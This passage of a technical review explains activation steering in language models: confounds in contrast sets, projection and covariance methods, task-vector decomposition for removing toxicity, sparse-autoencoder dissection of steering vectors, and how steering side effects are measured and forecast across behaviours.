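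Sometimes the necessary examples barely exist. If every formal text uses difficult words and no informal text does, then $v = t + u$, two of the four groups are empty, and no weighting can separate the attributes. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a similar case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Their main example is a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from or contradicts another. It always answered "entailment", even when asked whether Alice being married to Bob means she is married to herself. A vector computed from successful and failed answers raised its accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%, which looks as if the vector repaired its reasoning.

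Then they applied the same vector to questions that the model had already answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the steered model now also answered "contradiction" to many of these. On this task, answering "contradiction" almost always coincides with recognising a contradiction correctly, so a vector meant to capture success mostly captures the label. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by label, rewriting the examples with the labels swapped, or removing the label directions from the vector.

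### Side effects without a contrast set

Even perfectly balanced data wouldn't prevent every side effect, because the model may use one direction for several things. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives an early example. It used no contrast set and took its steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features and usually name them after the texts that activate them.

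Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. One of them, labelled "gender bias awareness", was active in discussions of gender bias. As its steering coefficient rose from -5 to 5, the model became more biased on BBQ, a question-answering test for nine kinds of social bias. Its gender-bias score increased by 10%. As a side effect, its age-bias score increased by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age.

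The political features behaved similarly. Over the same range, the feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

There are several possible reasons for the gender result. An automated method labelled the feature based on the texts in which it is active, and the feature's effect on the output need not match those texts. The steered model may also have emphasised gender so much that the benchmark counted its answers as biased. The scores were also noisy, with only ten samples per question. Whatever the explanation, a feature's label is not enough to predict the effect of steering with it.

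*Shifting Perspectives* later computed separate difference-in-means vectors for eight biases, including gender and age, and reports an average improvement of 12.8% on BBQ. This average doesn't show whether the gender vector also changes age bias.

### Projecting out a known direction

If the direction of the unwanted attribute is known, one can remove it from a steering vector by projection, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues deleted directions from activations. With $\hat u = u / \lVert u \rVert$, the new vector is

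$$v' = v - (v^\top \hat u)\,\hat u.$$

What remains is perpendicular to $\hat u$, and its length relative to $v$ depends only on the cosine similarity between $v$ and $u$:

$$\frac{\lVert v' \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert} = \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(v, u)}.$$

Removing a direction from a steering vector leaves 87% of the vector's length if their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 44% if it is 0.9. A larger steering coefficient can restore the length, but it also magnifies any errors in the remaining vector, by a factor of about 2.3 in the second case.

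The lost length matters only if the overlap exists in the model's own directions, and not just in the data. In the formality example, the target $t$ and the confound $u$ were perpendicular and only the data had mixed them, so removing $u$ from $t + 0.6u$ returns exactly $t$. If the model's directions for formality and difficult words instead had a cosine similarity of 0.5, projection would also remove part of $t$, and the result would have a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the formality direction. Balanced data would preserve all of $t$, including its overlap with $u$, so steering with the resulting vector would still push the activations somewhat towards difficult words.

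Projection also depends on a clean estimate of $u$, which is easy to get wrong. The obvious method is to compare all texts that use difficult words with all texts that don't. But in the example, 80% of the texts with difficult words are formal and 20% of the others are, so this comparison gives $u + 0.6t$. Its cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.88. Projecting it out of $v$ leaves

$$v' = 0.47\,t - 0.28\,u.$$

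The confound is as large as before relative to the target (0.28 is 60% of 0.47), but its sign has changed, so the vector now makes text formal and easy instead of formal and difficult.

*No Training Wheels* (2025), which deals with bias in classifiers, avoids this by comparing groups that belong to the same class but differ in the confound. Here, that would mean comparing formal texts that use difficult words with formal texts that use easy ones. Formality cancels out because both groups share it. The method still needs some examples of the rarer combination, but only enough to estimate one direction.

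In their experiment with the skewed topics, Xenos and colleagues knew the topic of every example, so they could compute the topic direction and project it out. This raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from the balanced dataset. Projection must have removed nearly half of the vector's length, apparently without harm because they rescaled every vector before steering. They also cite evidence that making vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee independent behaviour.

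### Estimating what other concepts share

Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, doesn't need topic labels. It relies on examples of several other concepts, on the assumption that variation in topic or style will appear there too. For each concept $c$, let $S_c$ be the average of $\tilde h \tilde h^\top$ over its examples, where $\tilde h$ is an activation minus the average over all concepts. This matrix records how far the examples lie from the common centre in each direction. The method then computes

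$$A = S_{\text{target}} - \frac{r}{n}\sum_{c \neq \text{target}} S_c,$$

where $n$ is the number of other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The leading eigenvectors of $A$ are the directions in which the target's examples spread out much more than the others do. The steering vector is the original difference projected onto these directions, so everything outside them disappears.

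With the skewed dataset, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which is 88% of what the method scored with balanced data. On the full AxBench test with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary difference-in-means vector and 1.03 for prompting for the concept. 23 human raters ranked five of the conditions (the new method, three other steering methods and no steering) in the same order as the LLM judge.

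The method can only detect a confound that also varies in the other concepts. If only the formal texts had bullet points, the projection would keep bullet points as part of formality.

### Removing what unrelated task vectors share

A similar idea works in weight space. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, split a task vector into a part it shares with other task vectors and a part unique to it. To reduce toxicity, they subtract only the unique part from the model.

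At each layer, a task vector is a matrix $W$ of weight changes. Its column space is the set of all outputs that this matrix can produce. Using the singular value decomposition $W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$, they compute for each task vector the matrix

$$P_i = U_iU_i^\top,$$

which projects any vector onto the column space of $W_i$. A direction that lies in the column spaces of both $W_1$ and $W_2$ passes through both projections unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of $P_1P_2$ with an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that is perpendicular to one of the column spaces disappears and has an eigenvalue of 0. In general, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between matching directions in the two spaces.

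Fine-tuning on different data never produces perfectly matching directions, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. If the columns of $Z$ are the shared directions, then

$$W_{\text{shared}} = ZZ^\top W, \qquad W_{\text{unique}} = W - W_{\text{shared}}.$$

This method is also a projection, but it removes many directions at once and finds them by comparing weight changes. Contrastive weight steering instead subtracts an opposite task vector, which cancels equal changes but keeps the directions in which they occurred. The projection requires the column spaces to be smaller than the whole space, because two full-rank matrices would share every direction and leave none unique to either.

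For the toxicity experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They compared the resulting task vectors with those of other Llama 2 models that people had published online, for example models trained on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and general instructions. They mention seven of these models in the main text but list ten in the appendix. Lower is better for the two toxicity scores. The control score is the average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, including GSM8K and MMLU:

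| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.17 | 34.9 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.90 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two control scores because each dataset has its own task vector. Model Surgery is an earlier method that uses linear probes on activations to select which weights to change. Damirchi and colleagues report a 47% reduction on ToxiGen, but the score fell by 47 percentage points, which is 59% of the original score.

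The unique part removed far more toxicity than the plain task vector and did less damage to general ability. This is expected if the plain vector contains a lot of general material, since subtracting that material harms the model before the coefficient is large enough to remove the toxicity. The unique part still lowered MMLU accuracy from 41.7% to 39.5% with the ToxiGen vector. Some of the comparison figures come from the earlier Model Surgery paper, so differences in training or tuning may explain part of the gap between the two vectors.

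With only two comparison vectors, both from chat models, accuracy on the control tasks fell fastest as the coefficient grew. The full pool gave the best balance. A higher eigenvalue threshold also hurt the control tasks because the method then misclassified shared directions as unique, but a threshold of 0.8 left more toxicity.

"Unique" therefore means unique relative to a particular pool of models. If none of the other models had learned to write more politely or more rudely, any change in politeness would stay in the toxic vector. The comparison also ignores sign, so a change that reduces toxicity can share directions with one that increases it. Meta had trained one model in the pool, Llama 2 Chat, to be a well-behaved assistant, so removing the shared directions could discard some of the toxicity information along with the general material, although the results suggest that enough remained.

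The same procedure could, in principle, separate narrower behaviours. To isolate flattery, for example, one might add a task vector for agreement to the pool. Damirchi and colleagues didn't test anything like this in language models.

### Decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

Projection needs a known confound, and the methods that compare a vector with other concepts or tasks need a suitable pool. Sparse autoencoders offer another possibility, which is to break a steering vector into parts and see what they are. For an activation $a$, an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes

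$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ makes all entries of $f(a)$ nonnegative and most of them zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature direction. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible.

Feeding a steering vector into an autoencoder trained on activations gives misleading results, as Mayne and colleagues showed with Gemma 2 2B. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ dominates the calculation. The strongest feature for their corrigibility vector had a value of 95.0, and the same feature was strongest for a vector of zeros, with a value of 89.1. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction that produced it removed components present in every activation. The autoencoder also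 can't produce the negative coefficients needed to represent a difference between two activations. About 51% of the features active on the contrast set were stronger on the negative examples, so the autoencoder can't represent their contribution to the difference.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid both problems by training a new autoencoder on the differences themselves. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, works as follows:

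1. Run the model on the positive and negative texts and record the activation at every token of the responses.
2. For each positive activation, find the negative activation in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity, and subtract it. Several positive activations may share a partner.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences, with about four features active at a time.
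4. Steer the model with each of the 16 directions, and have an LLM judge compare the answers with unsteered ones and describe what changed.
5. Keep the directions that are relevant to the positive texts, have the effect that the judge described, and don't duplicate each other.

Similar activations tend to come from similar tokens in similar contexts, so the pairing in step 2 cancels much of what the individual words contribute. It can't cancel an attribute that has no counterpart in the negative texts. The autoencoder's decoder has no constant term, so each reconstructed difference is only a weighted sum of the 16 directions. In step 5, judges score how well the steered answers match the description on a scale from 0 to 2, and a direction needs an average above 1 to be kept. A panel of judges then votes on which of the remaining directions are distinct.

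Hiramatsu and colleagues tried this on a vector for biomedical text. They took positive examples from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and negative examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. At layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, four directions remained after filtering. The judge described them as cell-signalling and gene-regulation terminology, medical treatment jargon, discussion of diseases and complications, and framing a topic in terms of research studies.

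To measure how consistent a direction's effect is, they steered the model on 128 everyday instructions and had a judge name the most prominent concept added to each answer. They converted these names into text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The difference-in-means vector scored 0.205, and the concepts it added ranged from mouse models and immune responses to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The four separate directions scored 0.329 on average (0.248 to 0.381).

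The filtering could have produced this improvement by itself, since it selects directions that have predictable effects. To check, Hiramatsu and colleagues took 16 random differences from the training data and filtered them in the same way. They also replaced the autoencoder with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. The number of surviving directions is in brackets:

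| Model and layer | Difference in means | Autoencoder | Singular value decomposition | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

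At layer 20 of Qwen, the random differences did slightly worse than the original vector, so filtering doesn't explain the improvement there. At layer 23 of Llama, they did almost as well as the autoencoder's directions, and the autoencoder's main advantage was that it found four usable directions instead of two.

The simpler method, singular value decomposition, scored higher than the autoencoder in three of the four cases, although it started with 32 candidates instead of 16 because a singular vector can point either way and the researchers tested both signs. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a direction has much to do with the data. At layer 15 of Llama, where the simpler method scored 0.554, its five directions included one for climate change and one for neural networks. Still, these results give little reason to prefer the autoencoder for its consistency.

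The better argument for it is that one can choose how fine the decomposition is. On a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe answers, increasing the number of features from 16 to 128 raised the number of surviving directions from 7 to 33 and made them more specific. With the singular value decomposition, the number rose only from 7 to 11.

A direction can also score high on consistency without being selective. One that always adds medical jargon would get a high score even if it also made every answer longer and more formal, because the judge names only the most prominent change. Most of the directions from PubMedQA concern topics rather than behaviours. Framing an answer in terms of research studies comes closest to a behaviour, since an answer about cooking could do it too. Nobody has yet shown that the method can separate praise from agreement or formality from reading difficulty.

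It also needs much more data than a difference in means. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 pairs of prompts and responses from each dataset, and LLM judges interpreted, scored and selected the directions without any human check. A second training run with a different random seed produced six directions at layer 20 of Qwen instead of four. They covered similar themes, but the judge described one of the new ones as "fabricated factual details". Anyone projecting such a direction out of a steering vector would first have to check whether it appears reliably across training runs.

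## Why separate directions can still change the same behaviour

Projecting one direction out of a steering vector leaves a vector perpendicular to that direction. This is geometric independence, which researchers can check without generating any text. People who steer models usually want behavioural independence, where one property of the output changes and the others stay the same. To check for that, they have to steer the model and score what it writes.

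A steering vector affects the text only through the layers above it, so its effects depend on how those layers respond. For small coefficients, steering with the vector for behaviour $i$ changes behaviour $j$ by roughly

$$\Delta_{ij} = \alpha\, r_j^\top v_i,$$

where $r_j$ is the direction in which an activation has to move to raise behaviour $j$ fastest. Behavioural independence requires $r_j^\top v_i = 0$, whereas geometric independence requires $v_j^\top v_i = 0$. The conditions are the same if $v_j$ and $r_j$ are parallel. A difference in means doesn't guarantee that, because it records how activations differ between two sets of texts, not how later layers use the difference.

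Two dimensions are enough for an example. Take two behaviours, A and B, with

$$v_A = (1, 0), \quad v_B = (0, 1), \qquad r_A = (1, -0.5), \quad r_B = (0.5, 1).$$

The vectors are perpendicular, and each raises its own behaviour by 1 when the coefficient is 1. But steering with $v_A$ also raises B by 0.5, and steering with $v_B$ lowers A by 0.5.

Steering vectors that overlap can also change behaviours independently. With $v_A = (1, 0)$, $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, $r_A = (1, -0.75)$ and $r_B = (0, 1.25)$, the cosine similarity between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is 0.6, yet each vector changes its own behaviour by 1 and the other by exactly 0. How often the angle between real steering vectors is misleading has to be measured experimentally.

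### Overlap between the Big Five vectors

The Big Five personality traits are a good test case because their steering vectors overlap a lot. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed one vector per trait from texts labelled high or low in that trait, taking a difference in means at each layer and then a weighted average over layers. They use neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. These are the cosine similarities:

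| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.334 | 0.246 | -0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | -0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | | | -0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | | | | -0.479 |

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Among the five trait vectors, only the pair for conscientiousness and extraversion comes close to that. The neuroticism vector has a negative similarity with the other four, which mostly have positive similarities with each other. In Llama, three principal components account for 96% of the variation among the five vectors.

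Some of the overlap may come from the texts, since characters written as agreeable are often written as calm too. The traits also correlate in people, as psychologists have found for openness and extraversion.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by making all five vectors perpendicular. They report that this substantially weakened the effect of steering, but give no figures. In their explanation, the traits share components that the model needs for coherent text, so removing these components pushes the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces. They settled on making a pair perpendicular only if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. In the table, that applies to openness and extraversion, and also to agreeableness and neuroticism if one ignores the sign.

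The selective vectors worked well on their own traits. In Llama, the steered trait's score on a 1-to-5 scale differed by an average of 2.64 points between positive and negative steering. But the paper reports no scores for the other four traits, so its results don't show whether the selective rule reduced side effects.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B and gave them a personality questionnaire as an interview. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers on all five traits, including those not being steered. The study compared the original steering vectors with versions produced by five methods of reducing their overlap.

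The strictest is symmetric orthogonalisation. If the rows of $D$ are the five unit vectors, then $G = DD^\top$ is the table of their cosine similarities, and the new vectors are

$$D' = G^{-1/2}D, \qquad D'D'^\top = G^{-1/2}\,G\,G^{-1/2} = I.$$

The identity matrix $I$ means every pair of different vectors has a cosine similarity of 0. This method spreads the adjustment over all the vectors. For two vectors with a cosine similarity of -0.554, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, each new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its original. Projecting the first out of the second would leave the first unchanged but reduce the second's similarity with its original to 0.83.

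With all five traits in Llama, the perpendicular vectors retained between 0.83 and 0.94 of the original signal. The next table is the cross-effect matrix for these vectors. Each row shows the effect of steering one trait, measured as the score with positive steering minus the score with negative steering:

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
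|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | -3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | -1.11 | -2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | -0.38 | 3.00 | -2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | -3.13 | -2.50 | -1.63 | 3.25 | -1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | -3.00 | 2.90 |

Although the vectors are exactly perpendicular, the openness vector changes extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changes openness. In nearly every row of the table, the four desirable traits rise together and neuroticism falls, or the reverse. This pattern accounts for about 88% of the table's sum of squares. The researchers describe it as movement along a broader social axis.

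Orthogonalisation removed all the overlap between the vectors but reduced the side effects only a little. In Llama, the average of the largest side effect for each trait fell by about 7%, from 3.08 to 2.86, while the average change in the steered trait stayed about the same (3.08 before, 3.14 after). The Ministral vector for neuroticism barely changed neuroticism. For the other four traits in that model, the average largest side effect fell by about 15%, from 2.98 to 2.53.

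These figures are noisy. The published values look like averages over only eight to ten questions. One of the other treatments apparently produced the same perpendicular vectors, yet its results differ from those in the table by up to 0.25 points. Noise of that size is small compared with side effects of two or three points, so it doesn't change the main result.

The judge may also rate a cheerful, eager answer as open, sociable, agreeable and calm. If so, part of the shared pattern comes from the scoring rather than the model's behaviour. Human ratings could help to separate these two causes, but the study has none.

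The paper also tests successive projection, which removes each vector's overlap with the ones before it, and concludes that the order of the projections destroyed the meaning of the traits. Flipped signs may be a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. Common routines for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped, and the reported retention fell as low as -1.00, the value for a vector pointing opposite to the original. In Llama, the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors had strong but reversed effects, changing their traits by -3.00 and -3.13, which flipping the signs back would correct. The conscientiousness vector also had almost no effect on openness, agreeableness or neuroticism, though it still changed extraversion by 2.33 points.

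The two papers disagree about the drawbacks of orthogonalisation. The earlier one reports weaker steering, while the later one reports that steering keeps most of its strength but fluency falls. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 under negative steering. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, because successive projection can leave little of the later vectors, whereas the symmetric version removes a little from each. The fluency comparison is also weak. Its baseline comes from the earlier paper, whose appendix prints a fluency prompt with instructions to rate the personality trait. This is probably a misprint, since the fluency scores don't follow the trait scores, but it is unclear what the judge assessed.

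### Side effects without a steering vector

Overlapping vectors can't be the only cause of side effects, because prompts have side effects too. Cho and colleagues found that prompting a model to be concise makes its answers seem less expert. This result comes from their 12-by-12 table of win rates against neutral answers, which has one cell for each pair of prompted and judged style features.

Many of the effects in the table track answer length. Answers prompted to be efficient were longer than neutral ones in only 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for answers prompted to be engaging. Longer answers generally seemed friendlier and more empathetic. But length doesn't explain everything, because a dense answer can be efficient without being short. Prompting for expertise made answers seem more efficient (66.0%) but less concise (42.5%), although efficiency and concision sound like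 nearly the same request.

Side effects were stronger in everyday conversation than in task-oriented requests, where GPT-5-mini showed only weak ones. The judge was Qwen3-8B, one of the three models tested. All the data are single replies in synthetic conversations, and side effects may differ in longer exchanges with real users.

In one experiment, a steering vector changed another behaviour far more than the one it was meant to change. Qwen3-8B became less efficient when prompted to be polite, so Cho and colleagues added a steering vector for efficiency. The win rate for efficiency rose only from 44% to 46%, while the win rate for politeness rose from 70% to 96%. Asking for both qualities in the prompt raised politeness just as much and also raised efficiency to 64%.

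### Measuring every side effect

Five traits or twelve styles are too few to show whether side effects follow a general pattern. Ong and colleagues measured them across their taxonomy of 67 behaviours, in three models. They built the cross-effect matrix as follows:

1. For each behaviour's vector, find the widest range of coefficients at which the text doesn't degenerate. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20% and also excluded repetitive text.
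2. Choose five evenly spaced coefficients within this range, from negative to positive.
3. At each coefficient, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts (ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests).
4. Have an LLM judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line through the 20 scores, with the coefficient on the horizontal axis.
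6. Average the 96 slopes.

Doing this for 67 vectors takes about 128,000 answers per model. Varied contexts matter because a behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear. A coding question, for example, gives a model little opportunity to calm a user down.

Ong and colleagues calculated the judge's score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which makes small changes visible. For example, if the judge gives 70% to a rating of 2 and 30% to a rating of 3, the score is 2.3.

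The slope for prompt $p$ is the covariance between the coefficient $\alpha$ and the score $s$ of behaviour $j$ over the 20 answers, divided by the variance of the coefficient. The entry in the matrix is the average slope:

$$g_p = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{96}}{96}.$$

Because the usable range of coefficients differs between vectors, they multiply each slope by the width $w_i$ of that range and report $\Delta_{ij} = w_iM_{ij}$. For example, if the range runs from -0.02 to 0.02 and the score rises evenly from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 10 and $\Delta_{ij}$ is 0.4 points.

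A straight line is only an approximation. A test for curvature was positive for 12% to 23% of the prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only slightly.

To separate real side effects from noise, they divided each average slope by its standard error and computed a p-value. With 3,432 pairs to test in each Gemma model, a threshold of 5% would produce about 170 false positives even if no vector had any side effect. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

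$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m},$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest. Roughly speaking, this limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%.

### How common and how large the side effects are

Side effects were significant for 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. On average, a vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

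Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Only 7% of the significant effects in Gemma-3-4B exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% in the other two models. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it refuses, which also made it volunteer more suggestions, by 1.09 points.

Some of the strongest effects seem almost inevitable given how the behaviours are defined. For example, steering towards minimal answers reduced initiative by 0.90 points, but the taxonomy defines minimal answers as giving only what the user asked for and initiative as going beyond it. Ong and colleagues tested mutually exclusive behaviours and found that such pairs are too rare to explain the general result.

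The measurements are fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the entries of the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, although this control was small.

### One pattern behind most of the effects

The matrix has a simple structure. Much of it fits

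$$\Delta_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j,$$

where $a_i$ is how much vector $i$ makes the model elaborate and $b_j$ is how much behaviour $j$ rises when the model elaborates. Vectors with a high $a_i$ make answers show more initiative, more examples and more explanation of prerequisites, and make them less punchy and minimal. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three models. After adjusting for the fact that some behaviours are more sensitive than others, the matrix has about five effective dimensions, whereas shuffled versions have 23 to 26.

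Elaboration seems to change what the answers contain as well as how long they are. Although the vectors with a high $a_i$ lengthen the answers most (correlation 0.93), a model based only on length explained 11% to 19% of the variance in the judge's scores. The pattern also remained just as strong when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the judge's usual response to length.

The rubrics aren't the main source either. Across unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. These behaviours vary fairly independently in ordinary text but change together under steering, so their correlations in ordinary text predict the side effects of steering poorly.

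The elaboration pattern dominates the largest side effects, but between 43% and 50% of the significant ones lie mostly outside it, so its 64% share doesn't mean that removing it would remove 64% of the side effects. In the Gemma models, much of the effect on safety behaviours such as refusal lies outside the pattern, while in Qwen the pattern accounts for most of that effect. Controlling for verbosity would therefore help more with safety in Qwen than in Gemma.

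### Side effects that run in opposite directions

In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours where each vector significantly changed the other behaviour, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This is plausible because a thorough answer can include caveats, whereas a model steered to disclose uncertainty may make fewer claims.

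Ong and colleagues tested whether both effects in these reversals were significant in their observed directions. Both were significant in all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 pairs they could test in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 pairs in Qwen.

Prompts produce similar asymmetries. Cho and colleagues found that asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (they give the win rate for expertise as 34.6% in one place and 37.8% in another). Asking for impartiality lowered the win rate for empathy to 40.1%, while asking for empathy raised the win rate for impartiality to 57.6%, perhaps because the judge counted active listening as a lack of bias.

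Cosine similarity can't represent an asymmetric effect. Whatever the vectors are,

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i),$$

so a forecast based on it has to be the same in both directions. If thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.3 points and uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.3, the best single prediction for the pair is 0, which is wrong both times. The same applies to any other symmetric measure. In the two-dimensional example above, where A could stand for thoroughness and B for uncertainty disclosure, the cosine similarity is 0 and the side effects are 0.5 and -0.5.

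Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between directions. They left out one behaviour at a time and predicted its row and column in the table of side effects. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Whitening, which rescales the activation space so that directions with a lot of natural variation count for less, raised the figures for the Gemma models to 22% and 23% but lowered the one for Qwen. Even 23% is optimistic, because one can't know in advance whether whitening will improve the prediction.

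Asymmetry only partly explains these low figures. A square matrix $M$ can be split into a symmetric part, $(M + M^\top)/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $(M - M^\top)/2$, which no symmetric measure can predict. The antisymmetric part made up 35% to 41% of the total squared effect, some of it noise. That total includes each vector's effect on its own behaviour, so the share is somewhat larger for side effects alone. An ideal symmetric measure could still have explained around half of the variance, more than twice what the best cosine measure explained, so the angle between two vectors also misses much of the symmetric part.

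A common safety check before steering a model is to compare the steering vector with the model's refusal direction and treat low similarity as a sign that refusals will stay intact. Across the steering vectors, the correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal was between -0.10 and -0.02. The data are too sparse to prove that the correlation is exactly zero, but they rule out the moderate positive correlation needed for the check to work.

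### Forecasting side effects before steering

A forecast can be asymmetric only if it describes the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. Ong and colleagues use the steering vector for the steered behaviour and a linear probe for the measured one. Frising and Balcells give another reason to separate the two, because the directions of greatest variance in their personality data didn't work for steering. Finding structure in activations is therefore not enough to control behaviour.

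The forecast requires between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers and no steering:

1. Record the activations for each answer at the layer where steering would occur and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. Have the judge score each answer on all 67 behaviours.
3. At the later layer, train a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour to predict its score.
4. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
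5. For each steering vector $v_i$ and each behaviour $j$, compute

$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)^\top r_j.$$

The matrix $W$ estimates what the steering vector $v_i$ becomes a few layers later, and the probe $r_j$ estimates how much this will change behaviour $j$. Swapping the two behaviours gives $(Wv_j)^\top r_i$, which can differ from $(Wv_i)^\top r_j$ in size and sign. The same method can forecast effects on behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

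They tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had withheld, and compared the predicted ranking of side effects with the measured one. These are the average rank correlations for a new steering vector, limited to behaviours with reliable probes:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
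| Probe without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real steered activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The propagation forecast is the best method that needs no steering, but its accuracy is far below the maximum possible. Copying the measured effects of a similar vector works better, but only if someone has already measured a cross-effect matrix for the model. The forecast's correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30 when less reliable probes are included.

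The probes seem to be the weak point. Applying them to the steered model's real activations removes any error in $W$, but clearly improves the forecast in only one of the three models. Ong and colleagues trained the probes on natural text, and suggest that steering moves activations outside the range found there. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation for new vectors rose to 0.65–0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extract, but refitting the probes requires the experiments that the forecast is meant to replace.

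The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the tenth of predictions with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

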